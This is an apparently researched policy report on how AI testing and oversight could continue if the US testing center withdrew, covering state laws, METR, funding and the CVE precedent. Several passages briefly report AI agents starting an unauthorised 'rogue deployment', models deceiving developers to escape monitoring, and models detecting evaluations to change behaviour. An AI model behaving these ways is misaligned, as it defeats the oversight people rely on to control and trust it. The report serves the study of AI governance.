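Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, such as events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. They must also publish a report with each new model, summarising their risk assessments and the role of any outside evaluators.

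New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach after amendments that Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated with legislators. It differs mainly in who receives the reports and how quickly.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Where incident reports go | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
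| Deadline for a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Enforced by | State attorney general | State attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

California also requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary, usually every three months, of the risks from models they use internally. These summaries could give the state information about models before release that the EU AI Act doesn't provide. But they contain the company's own assessment, and state officials have no right to test the models to check it.

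Neither law creates a team of testers like the US center's or sets a minimum number of staff. California's office mostly deals with disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. New York's financial regulator has more experience examining companies, but AI models are new to it too. Both offices can record what a developer tells them much more easily than they can judge whether it is true.

SB 53's definition of an incident limits what developers must report to California. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so an AI agent that escaped a test and attacked another company's computers might not qualify on that ground. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can also count, if this shows a much greater risk of catastrophe. The House of Representatives discussion draft of the Great American AI Act is broader because it lists "loss of control"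 of a model as a critical safety incident without requiring an injury.

The public sees only part of what the companies report. California keeps incident reports and internal risk summaries confidential, though its emergency office starts publishing anonymised yearly summaries in 2027. New York's office must also publish annual reports. Both could reveal a pattern of failures, but they will come too late to help someone decide whether to use a model today.

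The penalties are small for the largest companies. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million in under half an hour. A company could still face several penalties at once, and a public lawsuit by a state attorney general might worry investors more than the fine. Rost notes that SB 53 created the first mandatory incident reporting for these models but gave no one authority over their release. The state laws are therefore a poor substitute for federal testing, though a useful one for a federal reporting system.

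### Federal attempts to override state laws

Congress could remove the protection that state AI laws provide by preempting them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year ban on enforcing many of these laws. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1 that July, and a later attempt to add preemption to the annual defence bill also failed.

President Trump then tried to pressure states without Congress. In an executive order of 11 December 2025, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told the Commerce Department to identify laws it considered too burdensome, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband funding from states that had them. SB 53 remained in force because an executive order can't override a state law without an act of Congress or a successful court challenge.

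The House of Representatives draft would go further, with a section on the "federalization" of state laws that regulate AI model development. Congress had not passed a general preemption law by early December 2026, and the newer FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals would leave stronger state laws in place.

There are good reasons to want one national rule. A model released in California is available in every other state, and companies would have to track dozens of definitions and deadlines if more states passed their own laws. One expert federal regulator could also accomplish more than small offices in 50 states that each lack testers. California has tried to limit duplication by letting its emergency office accept incident reports made under an equivalent federal standard.

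But preemption also makes oversight depend more on one institution. The draft would give the center new duties, including testing work with American allies, while displacing state laws that could serve as a backup if the center stopped doing its job. A president who then weakened the center would weaken the only remaining domestic oversight of this kind. Congress could reduce this risk and keep most of the benefits of a national standard by setting a minimum that states can exceed, or by letting state duties resume if the federal system stops working.

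### Functions and their substitutes

In the table below, "full" means a body could do the job now without the cooperation of the US government or the developer. "Partial" means it covers only some of the work or needs someone else's consent. In the enforcement row, the EU and the states offer powers that the US center has never had.

| Function | UK institute | International network | EU AI Office | California and New York | Main obstacle |
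|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing closed models before release | Partial | None | None | None | Developers' consent and US export controls |
| Testing open-weight models | Full | Partial | Partial | None | Shortage of specialists |
| Tests using classified US information | None | None | None | None | US permission |
| Developing testing methods and standards | Partial | Partial | Partial | None | Less American participation |
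| Publishing findings about models | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Access and company confidentiality |
| Advising US federal officials | Partial | None | None | None | Officials' willingness to listen |
| Receiving incident reports | None | None | Partial | Partial | Narrow definitions; New York's law starts in 2027 |
| Enforcing rules on developers | None | None | Partial | Partial | Limited jurisdiction and possible preemption |

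## Independent evaluators and the funders they depend on

State officials in California receive developers' accounts of their own risks but have no right to test the models. Some nonprofits do test them. The best known is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), based in Berkeley, California, which studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. In 2026 it saw more of some companies' internal research than the UK institute did. But METR works by invitation and depends on donations, so it could lose its access or its money even if no government changed its policy.

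### What METR examined in 2026

The table shows four of METR's assessments that year.

| Assessment | Main question | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of Anthropic's sabotage report, March | Did the evidence support Anthropic's case about Claude Opus 4.6? | The unredacted report and other materials | Anthropic redacted parts of its public report |
| Frontier Risk Report, May | Could agents inside four companies run without permission? | The strongest internal models, their raw reasoning and non-public information | Companies could redact their own information or leave without explanation |
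| OpenAI monitoring pilot, July–August | How well did OpenAI watch its internal agents? | Code, documents and some staff | A broad summary only, and METR could not disclose redactions |
| Anthropic research study, August–October | How much was AI speeding up Anthropic's work? | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Anthropic could redact anything non-public, but METR could say that it had |

METR's May report, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, involved Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it very hard to shut down. Testing a model just before release would mostly miss this danger, because it arises while companies use their models internally.

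METR can also publicly criticise a company that has given it access, which a government office under orders not to publish could not do. In its May review of another Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. The section relied partly on a staff survey that METR thought was too small and badly framed to provide much evidence about the overall risk.

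Still, METR softens its criticism to keep its access. In the May report, it acknowledged leaving out some unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between the four companies, any of which could have withdrawn partway through without the public finding out. METR's openness about this makes its work easier to trust, but readers can't know what a less dependent evaluator would have written.

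The Anthropic study shows the trade-off most clearly. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR worked with the company's data for about 11 weeks to assess whether its models were improving faster and how much of the change came from AI. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the terms at length. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

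Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. That concern is reasonable, since publishing ways to speed up development could increase the risk METR was studying. But withholding the details means the public has to take METR's word for one of the most important findings of the year. Mowshowitz endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which METR has no power to do.

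### What evaluators cannot take over

METR and similar groups could do much of the US center's work on AI agents. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR says that at least one government unit already uses Hawk, its free software for running large numbers of tests. METR also had pre-release access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for an evaluation.

Independent evaluators could do much less of the work on weapons. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes government testers with national security expertise who help probe the company's safeguards against biological misuse. A nonprofit can hire biologists, but it can't give them access to classified information about weapons or arrange a test with the intelligence agencies. METR also specialises in what AI agents do on their own. When the Audacious Project, a group of donors who pool their giving, gave METR a grant, the research organisation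 RAND was to do the parallel work on misuse, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024).

The more general problem is that evaluators have no guaranteed access. In the OpenAI monitoring pilot, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher, who worked on devices that never left OpenAI's premises. OpenAI received 61 pages of findings, while the public got a summary, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI set similar limits when the two groups investigated the Hugging Face attack. They could study one week of the agents' activity and answer seven agreed questions, though OpenAI let them return twice for more data. They could not run the model responsible for most of the activity, which OpenAI had isolated after the attack.

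An evaluator can test models under a government's legal powers. METR already gives technical help to the EU AI Office, which could appoint it to test a model under the EU AI Act. An evaluator appointed this way would no longer need the developer's goodwill, but its access would end if the Office lost interest. Such appointments can therefore strengthen a public body but are a poor substitute for one.

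### The OpenAI dismissals

Outside evaluators also depend on employees willing to talk to them. In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, and the dispute that followed was partly about contact with METR.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the company told him it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. Balesni wrote that the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He denied sharing its intellectual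 property.

OpenAI said that all three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that its investigation found a breach of trust beyond what they had described publicly. In a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns. It also said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors. OpenAI did not say which information the researchers had mishandled, as the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) noted, so outsiders can't tell whose account is right.

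Outside evaluation could suffer under either account. If the researchers are right, OpenAI employees have learned that they can lose their jobs for helping an evaluator. If OpenAI is right, the company has a reason to restrict evaluators to approved contacts and documents. Evaluators often need someone inside to explain what a number means or mention a dataset they didn't know to ask for, and a signed access agreement can't secure that help.

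Korbak and Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI had not visibly done so by 22 October, when METR and Redwood published their summary of the monitoring pilot and OpenAI spoke of future research with them. This is only mildly reassuring, because the pilot had ended in August, well before the dismissals.

### How evaluators are paid

METR refuses payment from AI companies. On its About page, it lists individual donors, charitable foundations, several pooled funds and the UK institute as sources of funding, and says a small part of its income comes from the contract with the EU AI Office. If Britain cut the institute's budget, the cut could therefore also weaken METR, one of the groups best placed to fill the gap.

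METR has tightened its rules on donations. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, once wrote that it would consider donations from AI company employees if they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. METR now says it cannot accept any donation from employees of the leading AI companies. This makes it more independent but cuts it off from some of the people most likely to understand and support its work. Barnes wrote that METR must compete with AI companies for staff, and that fundraising limits its hiring.

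The companies still give METR large numbers of free tokens, the units of text by which developers measure and sell use of their models. The Hugging Face investigation alone used about $400,000 worth, by METR's estimate, at OpenAI's expense. If a company stopped supplying them, METR would have to raise more money or run fewer tests.

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, gets most of its money from grants and donations but also accepts some from large AI companies and from government, according to its *Support us* page. This makes it less dependent on philanthropists. A group that judges whether its clients' models are safe would find this arrangement harder to defend, but Epoch mostly does other work.

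### One funder's share

Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is by far the largest funder of AI safety work. Its money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder. The summer 2026 edition of Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* tracks the field's main funders, although its compilers call many of the figures best guesses and warn that some money may be counted twice.

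| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Other listed funders | Under $30 million | $50–63 million |

Coefficient therefore supplied more than 70 per cent of the listed money in 2025 and is expected to supply about 56 per cent in 2026. Without it, the other funders would have had to give nearly four times as much in 2025 to reach the same total. The list excludes most government spending and the companies' own safety research, so Coefficient's share of all AI safety spending is smaller.

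The 2026 estimate is uncertain. Alexander Berger wrote in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (March 2026) that its AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026, because staff might build new organisations instead. If it stayed at $400 million and the other forecasts were right, Coefficient's share would fall to about a third. That would make funding much more diverse, but much of the change would come from the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI. An evaluator that refuses company money might well refuse the Foundation's too.

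METR depends less on Coefficient's funding than the field as a whole does. Its published donor list does not name Coefficient, though it ends with "many others". Smaller research groups that train new evaluators or develop the methods METR uses may be unable to do without Coefficient's money. Coefficient more than tripled its technical AI safety grants in 2025, from $46 million to $157 million, so the field's dependence on it has mostly meant growth so far.

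### The FTX Future Fund

The field has already lost a major funder. The FTX Future Fund was a philanthropic arm of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried. When the fund opened in February 2022, it aimed to give away at least $100 million that year, and possibly as much as $1 billion. By September it had committed about $160 million to projects in AI safety, pandemic prevention and other causes.

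In early November customers rushed to withdraw their deposits from FTX, and the exchange could not pay them. The Future Fund's whole team resigned on 10 November, warning that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grants. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Some grantees had already hired people or signed leases because they were relying on the fund's promises.

Groups that had already received FTX money risked losing it too. US bankruptcy law lets an estate try to recover some payments made in the two years before the filing, so that creditors can share them. Effective Ventures, a group of charities, later agreed to return about $26.8 million, the amount it had received from FTX in 2022. The Alignment Research Center, where METR began as a team, said it intended to return a $1.25 million grant because the money morally belonged to FTX's customers and creditors.

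Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient, invited affected grantees to apply for replacement funding within days. It paused most new grants of this kind while it decided how to handle the sudden demand, then set a higher bar for funding. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn's money, offered faster grants. These efforts saved some projects but left the field more dependent on its largest remaining funder.

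### How fast philanthropy can withdraw

In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) propose a new international body to watch for AI systems operating outside human control. They want philanthropy to provide most of its money because foundations can plan beyond the next election and don't share a government's national interests. But they warn that an institution that relies on a few philanthropic funders can lose its funding "faster than electoral cycles change government".

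FTX's collapse supports this, since the Future Fund went from making grants to closing within a couple of weeks. The US center kept its regular $10 million a year through a change of president and a 43-day government shutdown. But one exchange's bankruptcy is weak evidence of how a foundation with diversified investments would behave. Such a foundation is more likely to change its priorities gradually and offer grantees a final year of funding, which gives them time to find other funders but may not be enough to keep them open.

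The paper's proposed mix has several parts:

- Foundations in different regions would provide most of the money, with a maximum share for any one funder or region.
- Governments would contribute through international organisations, so that no single one controlled the body.
- AI companies could supply model access, computing power and temporary staff under agreements that gave them no say over priorities or publication.
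- The body would treat company money that came through an intermediary foundation as company money.

Bollinger and colleagues estimate the cost at about $50 million over the first two or three years. They do not say what the maximum share should be. If, for example, every AI safety group had refused to take more than 25 per cent of its money from one funder in 2025, and the other listed funders had given about $154 million between them, Coefficient could have placed only about $51 million of its $400 million. Such a strict limit would have made the field more resilient but much smaller.

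A limit on any one funder's share makes more sense for the few groups whose findings have to be independent. A training programme can rely on one main funder, but an evaluator that might have to criticise that funder's investments or favourite policies probably shouldn't. Foundations are also unaccountable to voters, as the paper acknowledges, and those in this field tend to share views about which AI risks matter and how soon. A varied group of donors might keep METR funded and still neglect a danger that none of them worries about.

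### Other ways to pay, and what they depend on

Adding several funders is the easiest improvement, but AI funders may own similar assets. When Anthropic announced its first large investment round in May 2021, its investors included Moskovitz, Tallinn, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the organisation now called Macroscopic. Each has since been an important source of money for AI safety. They may have sold or given away some of those stakes, but a crash in AI company valuations could still reduce several donors' giving in the same year. Counting donors would not reveal this shared dependence on the AI boom. It also gives some donors an interest in what evaluators find, although METR's 2026 reports on Anthropic were not flattering.

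An endowment would free an evaluator from regular fundraising. At the cost Bollinger and colleagues suggest, their monitoring body would need roughly $17–25 million a year. To cover that by spending 4 per cent of its endowment annually, it would need to start with about $420–625 million, more than Coefficient gave to all AI safety work in 2025. The evaluator would then depend on financial markets and its own trustees. Nobody could easily punish it for an unwelcome finding or make it improve, even though testing methods that are good in 2026 may be useless by 2030. A reserve of two years' spending would cost much less and would protect it from a sudden withdrawal of funding.

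**Pooled funds** collect money from many donors and let one group of specialists choose the grants. METR has received money through several of them, including the Audacious Project and funds run by Longview. Pooling spares evaluators from asking each donor for money separately and makes it harder for any one donor to influence them. But evaluators then depend on the fund's managers. If the managers lose confidence in an evaluator, it could lose the support of dozens of donors at once.

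A **levy on developers** could raise far more. A charge of 0.1 per cent on a company with $20 billion in annual revenue would bring in $20 million, about enough to fund the monitoring body in *Signals in the Noise*. A neutral organisation would collect the money and choose the evaluators, so a company could not reward a friendly one or drop a critic. Evidence from pollution control is encouraging. Esther Duflo and other economists ran a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants had chosen and paid their own auditors. Those auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when they were actually higher. The economists assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors then reported more truthfully, and the plants polluted less.

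An AI evaluation is much harder to recheck than a smokestack, so the results may not fully apply. A levy would also depend on whoever sets it and appoints the neutral organisation. In the United States, it would depend on Congress to pass the law and probably on the executive branch, which could appoint weak managers or collect nothing. The money would no longer depend on donors, but it would face some of the same political risks as the US center.

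**Licensed verification organisations** would be private groups that a government approves to check developers against public standards, as the draft Great American AI Act proposes. Licensing could give evaluators a legal role and perhaps a right to see what they need, and several organisations could compete. But they would all depend on the licensing office, which under the draft would be the US center. An administration could weaken them by refusing licences, lowering the standards or leaving applications unanswered.

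If developers also chose and paid their verifiers, the system would have the same weakness as Gujarat's old one. Credit-rating agencies had a similar problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate mortgage investments and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later failed. A levy would fix the payment problem, and random assignment would stop developers from choosing a lenient verifier.

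For now, METR would probably benefit most from a mix of donors, a cash reserve and a limit on any one funder's share, because it could adopt all of these without a new law. But only a legislature can give it the right to enter a company or to publish what it finds there. Better funding can therefore make evaluators a more reliable supplement to government testing, but not a full substitute.

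## Preparing a handover before an institution withdraws

Foreign institutes, state officials and independent evaluators could each take over part of the US center's work, but they would need time to get access, people or money. Re-routing means moving a function, and whatever it needs, to another body when the first one withdraws. There is no public example of this in AI testing. In cybersecurity, re-routing almost became necessary in April 2025, when the world's shared catalogue of software flaws nearly lost its only funder.

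### One contract behind a global catalogue

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme gives each publicly known software flaw its own number. Before it began in 1999, one flaw could have several names. *CVE at a Crossroads* (Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek, 2025) gives the example of a flaw from 1991 that one database called "nfs-guess" and a scanning tool called "NFS file handle guessing check". An official advisory covered it under a third title, along with other flaws. Defenders had to work out that all three covered the same flaw.

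More than 530 organisations, including software companies and national cybersecurity agencies, can now assign CVE numbers, according to Government Executive's *A crucial cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (2026). But the programme's funding comes from a single US agency, CISA, and a single nonprofit, MITRE, operates it under a federal contract.

On Tuesday 15 April 2025, MITRE warned that its contract for the CVE program would expire the next day. CISA extended it late that night, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025). The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE* reports that the contract is worth $57.8 million and that the extension lasts 11 months, to March 2026.

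Accounts of the cause differ. CISA stated that there was "no funding issue", only a contract administration problem. A MITRE vice president said that CISA had "identified incremental funding", which suggests that money was at least part of the cause. A CISA official later blamed a delay caused by a broad review of contracts. The programme nearly stopped because of an administrative delay, and nobody claimed to have decided to end it.

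Board members responded by announcing the CVE Foundation, a nonprofit meant to reduce the programme's reliance on one government. One of its officers, Kent Landfield, said that CVE was "too important to be vulnerable itself", according to Security Boulevard's *CISA at the Last Minute Extends Funding for Crucial MITRE CVE Program* (2025).

### What moved and what people only announced

| Change | Status in late 2026 | Use if the US contract ended |
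|---|---|---|
| The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, supervises some of the organisations that assign numbers | Working; 20 organisations by August, 8 of them transferred from MITRE | They would keep a supervisor |
| ENISA joins CISA and MITRE at the programme's top level | Announced as complete on 3 December | ENISA could settle disputes in its own branch |
| VulnCheck, a private company, reserves blocks of CVE numbers | Done | Some new flaws could still get numbers |
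| European Vulnerability Database | Working, but relies on CVE numbers | It would need a new source of numbers |
| CVE Foundation | Founded; reconsidering its plans by March | It has no public right to take over the catalogue |
| Global Vulnerability Catalog with several funders | Proposed in October 2025 | None yet |
| A US statute for the programme | House leaders denied the proposal a vote in July | None yet |

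By August 2026, ENISA had taken over only eight organisations from MITRE, about 1.5 per cent of those that assign CVE numbers. Roughly a fifth of all such organisations are in Europe, so ENISA could take over more. Its new status as a top-level root lets it recruit and train European members, and existing ones can move to it voluntarily and in phases, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ENISA Joins CISA and MITRE As Top-Level Root in the CVE Program*. But in April, ENISA's head of vulnerability services described his team as "very small".

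The American funding also looks safer than it did. CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) reports that CISA and MITRE renegotiated the contract. According to its sources, the programme now has a protected line in CISA's budget and no longer competes for leftover money. Pete Allor, a co-founder of the CVE Foundation, called that "a huge change", though he was giving his understanding of what had happened. The contract is secret even from the programme's own board, whose January minutes (CVE Board, 2026) record another unsuccessful request to see it, along with an assurance that there was no "funding cliff in March". Users therefore have a better promise than in 2025 but can't check how much money it covers or when it ends.

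By late 2026, Europe had gained a share of the programme's management, but the United States was still paying for it. ENISA uses CVE numbers in its own database instead of a rival numbering system. Leiserson and colleagues explain that with a rival system, defenders would again have to translate between names and would miss some flaws. Using CVE numbers avoids this fragmentation but keeps the dependence on the American contract. The catalogue Leiserson and colleagues propose would avoid fragmentation without relying on a single funder. Several governments, charities and companies would pay for one shared list that kept all the existing numbers, and each country or region would build its own services on top.

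### The contract that did lapse

The US had already suffered a real lapse in a related service. The National Vulnerability Database adds to CVE records the details that defenders need, such as how severe a flaw is and which products it affects. NIST, the US center's parent agency, runs the database with contractors. Their contract lapsed in February 2024, and the work almost stopped.

NIST signed a new contract in May but did not have a fully trained team until November, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026). NIST had promised to clear the backlog by the end of September. That required processing about 6,200 flaws a month, but NIST never processed more than 5,000. The backlog grew from about 13,000 in June 2024 to more than 27,000 at the end of 2025.

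The lapse explains only part of this. The number of reported flaws was rising quickly, and the inspectors estimated that even a full, trained team could have processed only about 5,300 a month. NIST also had no strategic plan for the database. Still, a three-month gap in a contract left the database without normal staffing for about nine months.

CISA was available as a substitute for most of that time. It began publishing nearly the same details in May 2024, but NIST's software could not show which agency had written an entry. NIST didn't want CISA's work to look like its own, so it did not use the data until it had finished changing its systems in March 2025. CISA had the skill, the legal right and the money to do the work, but the missing label delayed NIST's use of it by ten months. A short rehearsal would probably have exposed the problem.

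### What an AI testing handover would need

The CVE and NIST cases suggest several conditions for a handover in AI testing, but these are inferences, since nobody in either programme was planning for AI.

Someone has to know when the first institution has stopped. CVE's users had about a day's warning, and only because MITRE spoke up. The US center could stop without an announcement, just as it stopped publishing most assessments in June 2026. Developers would notice quickly, because they can see whether testers are using their access. A developer could therefore agree to tell a named recipient if testing stops for, say, five working days.

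The successor also needs to be named before an emergency. The CVE Foundation appeared during one, without a contract or control over the catalogue. Leiserson and colleagues note that even the status of the programme's intellectual property is unclear to the public. For AI, naming a successor for each function would make more sense than naming one for the whole center. For example, the UK institute could repeat many cyber tests but not take over a test built on American weapons secrets.

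Permission to share data would be much harder to get than for CVE, whose records are public. US law makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority. Developers could solve much of this by agreeing in advance that a named successor may receive the model and the results so far if the center stops. This agreement would also give the successor the consent it needs to start testing. It wouldn't cover classified material, which only the government can release.

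Developers might refuse to sign because they would be giving access to a body they hadn't chosen for that model. They may more readily accept a limited clause that covers one successor and ends after a few months. The CVE Program also eased organisations' move to ENISA by making transfers voluntary and allowing a transition period. That approach works while the old supervisor is still there, but it would be too slow after a sudden closure.

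Staff and money have to be ready too. NIST needed six months to train a new team for work that is far more routine than testing an advanced AI model. A successor could shorten its training time by having a few people take part in the center's tests every year. CVE had no reserve funds, according to Leiserson and colleagues. At the US center's regular budget of $10 million a year, six months of its work would cost about $5 million. Officials generally can't pass unused federal money to a charity or a foreign government, so an outside successor would need another source for that reserve.

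### Inspect and other things that can move

Software is the easiest asset to move. The UK institute made Inspect, its testing framework, open source in May 2024. A tester gives Inspect a set of tasks, a procedure for getting a model to attempt them and a rule for scoring the answers. The tester can then run the same test on models from different companies, and other testers can repeat it. If the institute closed, other testers would have to maintain the code, because developers keep changing how outside software connects to their models.

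Many tests run on the developer's own computers, so a successor needs only an account to run them. Other tests require a copy of the model itself and hardware to run it on. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* cites an estimate that a cluster of 128 to 512 advanced chips would be enough for these tests. That is small by industry standards, but the cluster would have to withstand attacks by foreign governments, because a stolen model could be very dangerous. A successor without such a facility couldn't build one in a few weeks.

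The institution can hand over past test results if the developer agrees, but they are less useful without the people who produced them. A score of 40 per cent means little to someone who doesn't know how many attempts the model had or which failures were due to testers' mistakes. Classified tests are the hardest to transfer because American security clearances depend on a sponsoring agency, so a specialist who leaves for a nonprofit can't simply keep working with the same material.

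Personal trust is also hard to hand over. A new tester might get only the documents in the agreement, without the informal help that a developer's staff give to testers they know. Joint work before the handover would help more than any contract could.

### Would publishing the tests help developers cheat?

Publishing all the tests would make a handover simple, since any competent group could download them and start, but developers could also train on them, either deliberately or because the questions ended up in text collected from the internet. This is a particular problem for tests of dangerous abilities, where a low score is reassuring. A developer could lower a model's score without making it much safer by training it to refuse the published questions about pathogens, while it still answered the same questions in different words.

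Public tests might also be easier for a model to recognise. Rost notes that recent models can detect an evaluation and change their behaviour. Some questions about weapons are dangerous to publish whatever developers do with them.

These problems mostly concern the questions, so testers can publish the framework and keep the questions private. Inspect already allows this. The center could leave a sealed copy of its private questions with a successor and publish a digital fingerprint of the file, so that others could later check that nobody had altered it. Testers could also write new variants before each major release. If a model did much better on the old version than on the new one, they would have good reason to suspect that it had been trained on the old one. Each extra copy increases the risk of a leak, so one or two holders would probably be enough.

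### Three weeks before a release

Suppose that early in 2027 the US center stops testing three weeks before a developer plans to release a major new model. The developer has given the center access to the model, but nobody has prepared a handover. The timings in the table are rough estimates.

| Function | Who could act, and by what authority | How soon | What would be lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber testing | UK institute, by agreement with the developer; NSA, under the June 2026 order | Days with existing access, otherwise 1–2 weeks | A second result to compare |
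| Unclassified biological and chemical testing | UK institute or private testers, by agreement | 1–2 weeks | Depth, and the center's unfinished work |
| Classified testing | Energy Department laboratories or the NSA, with the developer's consent | Probably after release | Most or all of the test |
| Standards | NIST, under its existing statute | No urgent need | Little in three weeks |
| Publishing findings | Developer, under California law; UK institute, by its own decision | At release or soon after | An independent American account |
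| Advising the White House | NSA and White House science staff, by invitation | Immediately | A civilian technical view |
| Receiving incident reports | California's emergency office, under state law | Immediately | Expert help in judging the reports |
| Enforcement | Commerce Department, through export controls; EU AI Office, once the model is on sale in Europe | Days to months | Evidence on which to base a decision |

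The UK institute looks like the best replacement, but the reported US policy of testing new models first could delay its work. If that policy still applied and the US center never finished its tests, the British testers might have to wait until after a model's release. The US could prevent this at no cost by agreeing that the UK institute can start once American testing stops.

Three weeks is also very short for an independent evaluator starting from nothing. METR worked with Anthropic's data for about 11 weeks in its study of automated research. METR could test a narrower question much faster, particularly if it already had access to the model, but it probably couldn't reconstruct the center's whole assessment in three weeks.

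Preparation would give the successor much more time to test. Suppose agreeing on access and security takes ten days and setting up the tests takes another four, leaving seven days for testing. If the developer had already signed a handover clause and the successor had the software and questions ready, testing might start on the third or fourth day, leaving more than two weeks. Delaying the release by two weeks could help as much, but the voluntary system would not require the developer to do so.

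All of this assumes that the White House would allow a handover. If it had ordered the halt because it wanted less testing, preparation would protect only the work that private evaluators could do with the developer's help and the testing that anyone could do after the release.

### Published proposals for continuity

A memo by a Federation of American Scientists policy fellow is the closest to a continuity plan for the US center. It proposes enlarging the center, which would cost $155–275 million to set up and then $67–155 million a year. Congress would provide money for several years at a time, and a NIST Foundation could supply some if appropriations fell short. The center would borrow secure computing from the Energy Department until it had its own. It would also write protocols for emergency access to models.

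The memo's protocols are meant for an AI crisis, not for the loss of the center, but officials could adapt them by naming a successor. The rest of the plan mostly strengthens that one institution. The center would be less likely to run out of money, but it would be harder to replace because more of the country's specialists and secure equipment would be in one office.

Bollinger and colleagues take nearly the opposite approach. They propose a federation that no single country controls to detect AI systems outside human control. Its highest-priority sources would include conversations that users share publicly and public records of internet infrastructure. These sources don't require cooperation from AI companies or security agencies, so this work could continue if every testing agreement ended.

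This method has considerable limits. Bollinger and colleagues accept that open sources can't detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence, and they would rely on government institutes for access to confidential data. Their federation would monitor AI systems that people are already using, so it could notice trouble after the hypothetical release but couldn't replace the missing tests before it.

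Neither proposal specifies who should take over the center's unfinished tests. The clauses on developers' consent, the sealed questions and the notice of a stoppage are inferences from the CVE and NIST cases, and nobody has tested them in AI oversight.

### Would a substitute make withdrawal easier?

A government may be more willing to stop doing the work if it knows someone else will take over. A minister looking for savings could point to the successor and say the public would lose nothing. A budget office could also cite the successor to justify a cut, even if the successor could cover only half the work.

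The CVE case is some evidence against this. As Europe's role grew, the US agency, CISA, became more committed. In August 2025 a CISA official promised to "continue to fund" and improve the programme, The Record reported. The following month Andersen argued in *The Mandate, Mission, and Momentum to lead the CVE Program* that leading it into the future "belongs to CISA". Allor thought complaints from other countries had influenced the agency. But the public alarm in April might have had the same effect without any substitute. CISA had also been trying to keep the programme, so the case is weak evidence of how a government that wants to leave would act.

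A ready substitute makes withdrawal easier for a government that wants to save money, but a government that wants to prevent unwelcome findings gains nothing by withdrawing if the substitute publishes them. The US center costs too little for its closure to produce large savings, and the White House has so far restricted it without closing it. The desire to prevent unwelcome findings is therefore the more serious worry, and a substitute is a reasonable defence against it.

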